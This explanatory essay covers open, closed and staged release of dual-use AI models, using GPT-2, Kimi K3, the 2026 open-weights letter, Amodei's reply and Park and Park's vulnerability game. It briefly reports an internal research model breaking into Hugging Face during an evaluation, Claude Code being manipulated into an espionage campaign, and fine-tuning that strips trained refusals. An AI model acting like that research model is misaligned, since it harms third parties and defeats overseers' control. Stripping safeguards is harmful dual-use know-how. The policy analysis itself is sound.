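# Open, closed and staged release of dual-use AI, and the value of diverse, redundant defences

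## Ways to release an AI model, and what a layered defence is

A dual-use AI model is one that can be used both to protect people and to cause serious harm. The term predates its use for AI, and export-control law applies it to goods with both civilian and military uses. For AI models, most of the concern is about computer security and biology.

A model that can find unknown flaws in code is useful both to maintainers who want to repair them and to intruders who want to exploit them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey by more than 100 experts, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches software for such flaws, reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025, but similar tools may help attackers. A model that speeds up work on vaccines may also help someone make a pathogen. Several companies put extra safeguards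 on models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards are measures meant to stop harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters and account monitoring.

The developer of such a model has to decide who may use it and in what form. Most of the argument is about the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. In a closed release, people can use the model only through servers that the developer or a partner controls. In a staged release, the developer gives access to more people, or to more of the model, in steps, with checks between them. A defender-first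 release gives selected defenders the model before the public gets it.

### From internal use to full publication

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The table condenses them to five.

| Form of release | What the developer can still do | What users can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Monitor, refuse, patch and withdraw at will | Nothing directly | Gopher (DeepMind), as first announced |
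| Selected partners | Choose recipients, set terms, end the arrangement | Test the model within those terms | The larger versions of GPT-2 in mid-2019 |
| Hosted access | Monitor use, refuse requests, patch once for everybody, ban accounts, withdraw the model | Send requests, build applications, sometimes train the model further | Claude (Anthropic) |
| Downloadable weights | Set default safeguards and licence terms beforehand, offer newer versions afterwards | Inspect the weights, modify them, run the model privately | DeepSeek R1 |
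| Full publication | The same as for downloadable weights | Also study the training data and rebuild the model | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

When a model is used only internally, outsiders see only what the developer chooses to show them, and Solaiman warns that developers can cherry-pick samples. Internal use also does not always prevent a model from affecting outside systems. In July 2026 an internal OpenAI research model, running with reduced safeguards during a security evaluation, was the main driver of a break-in at Hugging Face, the platform where many developers publish their models. Commey (2026) recounts the case in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drawing on both companies' reports.

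A developer's control over a model it shares with partners depends heavily on what they receive. If they log in to the developer's servers, the developer can monitor their use and cut them off. If they receive the weights, the developer has little to rely on beyond the agreement. Solaiman notes that recipients can share a login or a screen, or send the files on, and that researchers in the same circles tend to do so. Choosing partners still makes it harder for strangers to get access.

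Hosted access covers chat applications and application programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software sends requests to the model. Every request passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can log it, filter it or limit how many a customer sends. Anthropic used these powers in 2026 after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the company banned the accounts, reported them and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards. Hosted access also has drawbacks for honest users, because the provider can see their prompts, users cannot examine the weights, and the model they have built on may change or disappear.

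The biggest difference among the release options is between hosted access and downloadable weights. A developer that hosts a model controls the machine that runs it, so it can monitor use, refuse requests, patch the model and withdraw it. It loses all four abilities over copies that people download. With downloaded weights, a hospital can run the model without sending patient records to anyone, and a university can fine-tune it (train it further on its own examples) to work in a minority language. Fine-tuning can also undo the refusals the developer trained in. Bengio and colleagues also point to a slower problem: companies that build products on open weights inherit their flaws, and the developer can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it.

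Most downloadable AI models are open-weight, though people often call them "open source". Open weights are the finished product of training. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open source AI also requires the code that processed the data and trained the model, with enough detail about the data for others to re-create it. The licence must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. Meta's Llama models do not meet this definition because Meta withheld the training code and attached restrictive licence terms. EleutherAI, a decentralised research collective, made GPT-J fully open source and published its training dataset. The distinction matters less for misuse, because running or altering a model requires only the weights. It matters more to researchers who want to know where a dangerous ability came from, or to train a similar model without it.

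### Publication runs one way

A developer that keeps its model's weights closed can still publish them later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Hugging Face and similar platforms can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the files can keep and share them. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to wait whenever waiting might bring new information. However, defenders who go without the model in the meantime cannot recover the lost time.

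A developer that holds back a model's weights may also lose the option to wait, because the weights can leak or be stolen. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they judged that security at some developers may be too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker.

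### GPT-2: 264 days

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate the production of spam, phishing messages and abusive or faked posts. It published a version less than a tenth of the size and withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the matter.

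OpenAI released the larger versions in steps. In May it published a version with about 350 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security. In August it published the next size, about 770 million. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the time between releases allowed for analysis of risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI expected to publish the last version within a few months, but said a partner's findings or malicious use of the August model could change the plan. It could not undo the release of a version, but it kept control of any larger ones. It published the largest version's weights on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement.

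OpenAI reported what it had learned when it made that last release. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people how credible they found the model's text, and the largest version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to publish. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, which showed that extremists could do the same. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, but the company thought this was too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had come across talk of using the model for spam and phishing, and it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

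This is thin evidence for or against the delay. GPT-2 may never have been much use to spammers, the pauses may have helped, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed. Other models make the delay's effect even harder to judge. An outside replica, OpenGPT-2, appeared in August 2019 and cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, and by November other groups had released language models larger than GPT-2. These were substitutes, meaning models or other routes that give an actor roughly the capability a developer is withholding. OpenAI still finished its staged plan, to give the field one complete example to study.

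### Kimi K3: eleven days

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 1,900 times as many as GPT-2. Anyone could use it the same day through Moonshot's applications and API. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 27 July, and it did so on that date. It said it was delaying the weights to settle technical details with the companies that would run the model and with the maintainers of open-source software. It did not mention a safety check in the announcement. Kimi K3 therefore came out in two steps, but it was not a staged release in the sense that GPT-2 was.

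The files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Moonshot AI recommends running them on 64 or more accelerators, specialised chips that do the arithmetic for AI, linked by fast connections. This is advice for running the model efficiently, so a patient user might manage with fewer, but not with an ordinary PC. Commey concludes that being able to download a model can be very different from being able to use it, and that a small hospital and a national laboratory do not gain the same thing from its publication. Open models vary greatly in size, and the smaller of the two gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025, runs in 16 gigabytes of memory.

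People without 64 accelerators can rent access to K3 from a hosting company. On the day the weights appeared, Willison counted seven providers offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Publishing the weights turned one hosted service into several, each able to set its own monitoring rules, so a user banned by one host can try another. The licence gives Moonshot some control over the larger hosts. A company that sells access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Such a licence restrains companies that want to avoid being sued. It also doesn't fit the usual meaning of open source, and Moonshot itself uses the term "open weight".

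### Who publishes weights in late 2026

The leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, while Chinese companies lead in open weights, as Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* reported in August. The main Chinese publishers are Moonshot, Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek and Z.ai (GLM). In Europe, Mistral publishes large open-weight models. The best open models trail the best closed ones by months.

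Several companies, including OpenAI and Google, keep their strongest models closed and publish the weights of others. Meta, for years the best-known American advocate of open models, now does the same. In October 2026 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which its head of AI, Alexandr Wang, called the most capable American open-weight model to date. Days earlier, it had announced two more advanced models that it is keeping closed, according to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). In TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang explained that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Developers evidently make this choice model by model, so a company's reputation for openness is a poor guide to what it will do with its next dual-use model.

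### Layers of defence and the Swiss cheese picture

However a model is released, its own safeguards are only part of what prevents a harmful request from leading to harm. Engineers use the term defence in depth for protection by several layers, arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The usual illustration is the Swiss cheese model, which the British psychologist James Reason developed to explain accidents in complex systems such as aviation and hospitals. Each slice of cheese is a defence, and each hole is a way for that defence to fail. A threat that passes through a hole in one slice will probably be stopped by a later one, so an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

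Suppose someone asks a hosted model for help making a dangerous virus. A filter on incoming requests may catch the question. If it does not, the model may refuse, a second filter may block the answer, or the provider's staff may notice a pattern in the account and close it. Other layers are outside the provider's control. Bengio and colleagues list some of them: companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences and check their customers, early detection networks can spot an outbreak, and governments can stockpile vaccines. Against cyberattacks, the outer layers include a second proof of identity at login, networks divided to limit an intruder's movement, and backups the intruder cannot reach.

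Redundancy means having more than one defence that can stop the same harm. The filters on requests and on answers are redundant against the virus question, since either could stop it. A spam filter on the same service is another defence, but it adds no redundancy against that harm.

Defences are diverse when they differ in design, supplier or method, so that they tend not to fail on the same attack. Two filters that one supplier trained on the same examples will probably miss the same cleverly worded question. A filter paired with an investigator who checks payment records and account histories is more diverse, because wording a question to get past the filter doesn't hide the payments.

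A common-cause failure is a single event or flaw that defeats several defences at once. For example, someone who steals an administrator's password could use it to switch off both filters and the logs, if the account has that access. Publishing the weights can have a similar effect on the developer's own layers. A person who runs a private copy bypasses the developer's filters and account monitoring, because these run on the developer's servers. The trained refusals come with the download, but fine-tuning can remove them. DNA screening, repaired software and vaccines remain in place, so open release makes protection depend more on these outer layers.

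The same kind of failure can affect many organisations at once. If many hospitals, banks and power companies rely on one model to detect intruders, a trick that evades the model exposes them all. This shared reliance is called a monoculture, a term from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's crop if every field grows the same variety.

Reason's picture fits attacks less well than accidents such as hospital errors, because attackers deliberately look for the holes. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly combine trained refusals with filters and monitoring, but that attackers still get past these safeguards at a high rate. An attacker whose request fails can reword it and try again until the provider notices. Bengio and colleagues add that an attacker who has the weights of a similar open model may be able to use it to find the closed model's vulnerabilities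 on a private machine, where no provider is watching.

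## The case for open release

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that many other companies signed, appeared on 24 July, eight days after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), K3 prompted the letter because a Chinese model that anyone could download had come close to the best American ones. US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models, and the signatories wanted to prevent restrictions on open weights in general.

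Reports differ on how many companies signed, mainly because the list kept growing. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, gave 35 at the launch, while PPC Land, a marketing news site, gave 77 for the same day. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft counted more than 270 on 3 August. The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral, as well as Google and OpenAI, which keep their strongest models closed. Anthropic is the best-known company that did not sign. Some signatories have money at stake. For example, Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune that wide use of open models could raise Nvidia's chip sales.

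Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories say that open weights let a startup or a university build on an advanced model without training its own or paying top prices for every task. Customers can also keep their data on their own machines and avoid dependence on one supplier. Few people dispute this, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with most of it three days later. The disagreement is about safety. Advocates of openness make four claims that are easy to confuse but logically independent. They say that outsiders find flaws, that defenders need tools as good as the attackers', that control by a few firms is itself a danger, and that restrictions bind only people who obey the law.

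### Four claims about safety

**Outsiders find flaws.** The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. In their view, open-source software showed that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. Researchers who have a model's weights can study its behaviour, look for vulnerabilities and build safeguards. A closed model may fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect.

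**Defenders need equal tools.** Attackers already use advanced AI, so the signatories want network defenders to have models of comparable ability to simulate and detect attacks. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes a broader version of this argument in *d/acc* (2025). He calls for faster work on technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, such as air filters, open-source vaccines and secure software, and wants them spread without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks the two aims belong together because free and decentralised societies do well when defence is easy, whereas easy attack leaves people either at constant risk of catastrophe or under a protector who stays in charge for good.

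Buterin has long favoured open source for this work, and the cryptocurrency news outlet Unchained quotes him endorsing "a security-focused open-source movement" over closed corporations. But he criticises enthusiasts for decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence, because spreading a technology that favours attackers leaves everybody exposed. If legal liability proved too weak a check on AI, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. His argument therefore supports publishing a dual-use model only if publication helps defenders more than attackers, and whether it does is disputed.

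**Control by a few firms is a danger.** The signatories warn that a handful of closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. Closed models can cause trouble too. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points to the July break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve open weights. There is also a political worry about who decides what everyone else may do with AI. Buterin argues that the risk often comes from central institutions. His examples are from Covid-19, where research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic and the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about governments than companies. It sees open models as a guard against officials interfering with people's access to information, and argues that restricting them is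 currently riskier than the models themselves.

Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, worries about the power of AI companies. By Mozilla's figures, open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue. He compares users of closed AI systems to farmers who bought their tractors outright and found that the manufacturer still controlled the software. However, he also thinks that power is moving from the models to the software around them, which determines what an application can remember, access and do. A company can keep that software closed even if the model is open. Few organisations have the hardware to run K3 themselves, either. Open weights therefore make it harder for a few firms to control AI, but they do not rule it out. Someone who accepts this argument could expect open release to lead to more cyberattacks and still prefer it,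 to avoid a concentration of power.

**Restrictions bind only the law-abiding.** In 2023 Amodei told the US Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". A developer that publishes weights gives up the power to cut off abusers. Krikorian replies that this power comes from the contract for hosted access, so it applies only to a lab's own customers, and the people Amodei fears were never customers. Most of the companies that publish the strongest open weights are beyond the US government's reach, and Hugging Face already hosts two million open models. Amodei himself concedes that banning American businesses from using open weights would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

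Krikorian is right about bans on use but goes too far about customers. In 2026 Anthropic banned accounts on its own service over work that could have supported biological weapons. Withholding a model's weights also differs from outlawing the use of published ones, because a criminal can ignore a law but cannot download weights that nobody has released. How much that matters depends on what substitutes are available.

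### Kerckhoffs's principle

The idea that openness makes systems safer is older than AI. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it "without causing trouble". An army can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing the whole system takes far longer, so only the key should need to be secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used." Security engineers now apply the same thinking well beyond ciphers, and use "security by obscurity" as a term of abuse for protecting a system mainly by hiding how it works.

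Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system can make an attacker's work harder. They object to relying on secrecy, because designers then feel safer than they are and people who would have found the mistakes are kept out. Secrecy also lets companies neglect repairs. The security expert Bruce Schneier has recalled that before researchers routinely published software bugs, companies denied the bugs existed and did not bother to fix them.

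The tradition allows for delayed publication. Under coordinated disclosure, now common practice, a researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes it later, so that the developer has time to fix it. Schneier has also warned that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws they find. Hall and colleagues describe a case in which openness was both instructive and harmful. Organisations published supposedly anonymous data, including Netflix viewing histories, and researchers showed that they could identify people in it. The field learned not to trust such anonymisation methods, but nobody could take the data back.

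### Why closed systems attract the wrong searchers

Security experts based their dislike of obscurity mostly on experience. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, October 2026) gave this view a mathematical basis with a model from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

The players are people who search for vulnerabilities. "Good hats" report what they find so that the owner can fix it, and "bad hats" exploit it or sell it to someone who will. Each player picks one system to search, or none, and whoever first finds a flaw in a system wins it. Bad hats usually have more to gain, because theft or extortion can bring in millions of dollars, while a good hat may get a modest bounty, some professional credit and the satisfaction of helping.

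Systems are either open or closed. An open system costs nothing to examine, and a closed one costs an amount *k*. In Park and Park's sense, an owner can make a system more open by publishing its design, promising not to sue honest researchers, or paying them for reports.

When several people search the same system, their chances depend on skill. Each player has a weight *w*, which rises with skill, and wins with probability

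*p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ).

If two players with weights of 3 and 1 search the same system, the stronger one wins 75% of the time. A player who searches alone always wins, so a system that nobody else is searching is attractive to any player able to enter.

Let *V* be what a player gains from winning, and let *p*ₒ and *p*꜀ be that player's chances in the open and the closed system. Searching the open system is worth *V* × *p*ₒ on average. Searching the closed one is worth *V* × *p*꜀ − *k*. The closed system is therefore the better choice when

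*p*꜀ − *p*ₒ > *k* / *V*.

The larger the reward, the smaller the improvement in the odds needed to justify the cost of examining a closed system. Suppose that cost is $10,000, and a win is worth $20,000 to a good hat and $40,000 to a bad one. The good hat will examine the closed system only if the chance of winning there is more than 50 percentage points higher than in the open system. The bad hat needs a difference of more than 25 points. If the difference is 40 points for both, the bad hat searches the closed system, while the equally skilled good hat, who would have reported the flaw, is put off by the cost and searches the open one.

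### What Park and Park prove

Their results describe an equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own plan. The simplest version has two players and two systems, identical except that one is closed. Park and Park prove that the winner of the closed system, if there is one, is more likely to be a bad hat than the winner of the open system. This holds as long as *k* is no more than half of what a bad hat gains by winning. If *k* is higher, both players may choose only the open system.

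That result compares only systems in which somebody finds a flaw. A closed system might still be safer overall if people rarely searched it. Park and Park's main theorem addresses this by allowing many players of differing skill and motivation, and many systems of differing value and cost. With enough players, somebody finds the flaw in almost every system. In every equilibrium, any open system is then more likely than any closed one to have its flaw found first by a good hat, and less likely to have it found first by a bad hat.

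The theorem needs several conditions:

- Bad hats must tend to value a win more than good hats do, and this must remain true among the most highly motivated players.
- Enough people must be searching. Park and Park calculated cautious estimates for a population in which a fifth of the players are bad hats. If good hats value a win half as much as bad hats on average, between 6 and 28 players are enough, depending on the cost and on how much skill matters. If they value it 95% as much, the estimate ranges from 15 to 4,303.
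- At least some good hats must be able to examine open systems at no cost. If everyone has to pay even a little, the proof may fail, though Park and Park expect the result to survive for realistic numbers of players.

They also assume that good and bad hats are equally skilled. A real difference in skill could strengthen the result or weaken it.

The theorem covers who finds a flaw first, but not what happens next, including whether anyone repairs it. A good hat's discovery counts as a success in the model even if the report sits unread for months. This gap is significant in 2026 because AI tools find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. Park and Park also know of no rigorous test of the idea against real data. Such a test would be hard to design because nobody can observe how a closed system would have fared if its owner had opened it.

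### A model as target and as tool

An AI model can be the target of an attack, as when someone tricks a hospital's AI assistant into revealing patient records or hides a backdoor in a model that a bank relies on. It can also be the attacker's tool, used to break into the hospital's other software or to design a virus. The dispute over dual-use models is mostly about their use as tools, whereas Park and Park's theorem is about flaws in a target.

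If the model is the target, the theorem supports the claim that outsiders find flaws. Good and bad hats race to find the same weakness, and the hospital benefits if a good hat finds it first. But the theorem fits open weights imperfectly, because repairs may never reach the downloaded copies and running a model as large as K3 is far from free, although users sometimes find flaws by accident. A developer can also offer much of what Park and Park call openness, including bounties, documentation and a promise not to sue, while keeping the weights closed. The theorem is a good argument for inviting scrutiny, but it does not show how much publishing the weights would add.

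When an attacker uses the model as a tool, there may be no flaw to find, because a model that writes a working attack on request is doing what it was trained to do. A prompt that gets past the model's refusals does expose a flaw, and a researcher who reports it can help the developer fix a hosted model. But someone who has downloaded the weights can fine-tune the refusals away.

Park and Park discuss AI as a tool for finding flaws in other software. They expect it to bring in more searchers. It may also discourage good hats, whose reports go unfixed, and make exploitation easier for bad hats. Either change would strengthen their case for open software over closed software. But their comparison assumes the AI tools already exist, so a developer can't use it to judge whether publishing another one would lead to more attacks or fewer.

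Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should be designed so that an enemy can steal it without causing trouble, has a similar limit. A dual-use model does not meet this standard, because developers withhold it to prevent the trouble an enemy could cause with it. A developer that keeps such a model closed should not rely on the weights staying secret, and defenders should prepare for attackers who have the model, but the principle is not a reason to release it.

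Security researchers have overwhelmingly supported work on two dual-use tools, encrypted messaging and Tor (a network that hides who is communicating with whom), although criminals use both. The features that help criminals also protect journalists and dissidents, and researchers cannot reduce the harms of a tool they cannot study. Hall and colleagues see only "limited parallels" with the misuse of AI and say the right answer depends on context. One difference is that encryption mainly shields its users, while a dual-use model can also help them attack others.

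The theorem does not address whether defenders need equal tools or whether control by a few firms is dangerous. It has more in common with the claim that restrictions bind only the law-abiding, since in both cases a barrier keeps out well-meaning people and lets determined ones through. Burdensome identity checks on a hosted model might work this way, if honest researchers gave up and attackers persisted. But in Park and Park's model, anyone willing to do what the barrier requires can get in. Weights that a developer has not published cannot be obtained that way, unless someone leaks or steals them.

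### Amodei's objection and the open side's answer

Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. Critics had accused his company of wanting the government to ban its open competitors. He denied ever advocating a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he rejected the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

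Biology is his main example. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. If so, giving both sides the same model would help the attacker first, because the defenders' copy would not speed up factories or clinical trials enough to keep pace.

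This objection is somewhat unfair to the letter's wording. The signatories write that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that defenders need comparable models, but they do not say that defenders always gain more. Still, their advice to avoid early restrictions is hard to justify for a model that gives attackers a large advantage. Their argument about defenders also covers only cybersecurity, and they do not mention biological weapons.

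*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) replies to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills humanity with a biological weapon. Buterin argues that defence against a virus can begin before there is a vaccine. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. In *d/acc* he imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months, because filtered air has already slowed its spread and 60% of people follow basic advice from pocket air testers.

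Such defences would work against many viruses, including new ones, and people could install them in advance, so they are a better reply to Amodei than faster vaccines. But Buterin's comparison assumes an AI that can already transform the physical world. The danger Amodei describes could come earlier, with a model that can help design a virus but cannot refit buildings. Publishing the weights does not get the filters installed, and the attacker keeps the advantage until the filters are in place.

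The two sides also disagree about what to do while the answer is unknown. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and object to assuming that closed systems are safer. Amodei wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for a product its maker can recall, but much riskier for published weights, which cannot be recalled.

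## The case for keeping weights closed

The first argument for withholding a dangerous model's weights is that a developer cannot recall them if it discovers an unexpected ability after publication. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore advise developers to assess how capable a well-resourced team could make the model through further training, rather than how capable it is as released. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that itself publishes the weights of its GLM models. They also warn that small risks accumulate over successive releases, even if each release looks acceptable on its own.

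### Use that nobody can see

Attackers who use a leading hosted model risk exposing their techniques and targets to defenders, because the provider can see their requests. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that this risk deterred intruders and helped to limit their use of AI agents for about nine months. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released with open weights in June 2026, removed the deterrent because intruders can run it in private.

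People misuse closed models too. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated its programming assistant, Claude Code, into carrying out most of the operation. BISI's *Anthropic AI cyberattacks*, a briefing on the case, calls it a sign that AI is lowering the barriers to advanced attacks. Hosting the model let Anthropic discover the campaign and tell the public, though it did not prevent the campaign. Providers can also be slow to notice problems. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out that OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem when its own models broke into Hugging Face in July.

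The lack of monitoring also makes it hard to judge how much harm open weights have done. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, credits this finding to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. The finding counts against the most alarming predictions, but a victim may be unable to tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine, so some attacks could have gone unattributed.

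### One altered copy is enough

Removing a model's trained refusals takes some skill, but only one group has to do it. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team could remove the safeguards and publish its own version, which ordinary users could then download and run. The average criminal's lack of skill therefore offers little protection. People also share tricks for getting past a hosted model's refusals, but a provider that learns of a trick can try to block it for all users.

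Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take a lot of computing power to run and modify, so well-resourced groups account for most of the risk from them.

### Weighing a rare catastrophe

The argument for keeping weights closed is that a single harmful use of a dangerous model could outweigh the benefits to everyone else, even though most people who download it will do nothing harmful. The 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Its author guesses that such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year on average than if they were available only on servers with good safeguards.

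Most of those expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which by the author's figure killed around 30 million people. The author puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. A 0.1% chance would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate of 100,000 implies either a chance nearer 0.3% or some pandemics worse than Covid-19. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the expected damage is between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. To break even, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than hosting the same model would, which the author doubts.

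These are one person's guesses, and they depend heavily on how many competent people want to start a pandemic. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, is less pessimistic. The blogger notes that the median attack in Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorism killed nobody. AI will presumably make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and the blogger expects governments to ban open weights after the first small successful attack. The blogger concedes that attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no small attack comes first. Even a quick ban could not retrieve copies people already had.

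### Bostrom on openness in the short and long term

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, examined whether AI developers should share their work. By openness he mainly meant publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as possible. He thought the short-term effects were mostly good, because copying software costs almost nothing and more people would benefit from existing techniques. He was less sure about the effects over a period long enough for new research. Forcing every company to share could weaken the incentive to invest, whereas one developer choosing to share more would probably speed progress.

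Bostrom considered two long-term problems raised by extremely advanced AI. The control problem is how to design a system that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people it empowers use it for the common good.

Bostrom's main worry about control was racing between developers. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test a control mechanism after the rest of the system works. A developer with a long lead can accept the delay, but in a close race someone less careful would overtake it. The same applies if safety makes a system less capable. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which few developers could tolerate with rivals just behind them.

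The risk also grows with the number of rivals. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *q* of going ahead without adequate safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 10%, the chance is 19% for two developers and 65% for ten.

Bostrom thought openness would make a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI. But it would also reduce the chance of a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making body at the top that can solve global coordination problems. He feared that some future technology might make attack cheap and defence prohibitively expensive. The more independent groups had such a technology, the more likely it was that one would use it.

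Bostrom tentatively concluded that sharing code and science would tighten the race to develop AI and, on balance, increase the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity's future. People who care mainly about those alive today might still prefer openness, because it could bring the benefits of AI sooner. Bostrom also saw long-term benefits in letting outsiders take part. Outside criticism may help safety work most, because developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, which are easier to measure objectively. He favoured openness about safety methods and about a project's goals.

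He also considered having developers start open and close later, since early discoveries would spread anyway. But a developer that can change its mind, as Meta has since done, cannot credibly promise to share advanced AI.

Bostrom's argument about racing applies less directly to published weights than to code and ideas. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can use it, but training a better model takes far more computing power. Astral Codex Ten draws this distinction when explaining why critics of OpenAI's original plan to be open had feared that anyone with an open model could become a leading lab. The argument applies more directly if a release reveals valuable training methods, or if the model can do much of the research itself.

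### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic is the company most closely associated with keeping weights closed, but it does not ask for all dangerous weights to stay closed. In a post of 27 July 2026, Dario Amodei rejected a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries most that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than America's and use them for military superiority or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to this danger, and thinks the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for an army. He also worries about misuse for cyber or biological attacks and about serious alignment problems, and thinks open weights may carry more of these risks than closed ones.

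Amodei supports three measures. The first is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. The second is for governments to deter industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The third is to require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He wants the tests to determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk.

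Amodei does not say what should happen to an open model that fails. Astral Codex Ten calls his statement ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so support for harmless ones may soon exclude the best. Two months after Amodei's post, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits on its own and had no meaningful safeguards, though it acknowledged that defenders could also benefit from the model. If the report is right, at least one leading open model already falls outside what Amodei called a public good.

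### Self-interest, and critics with nothing to sell

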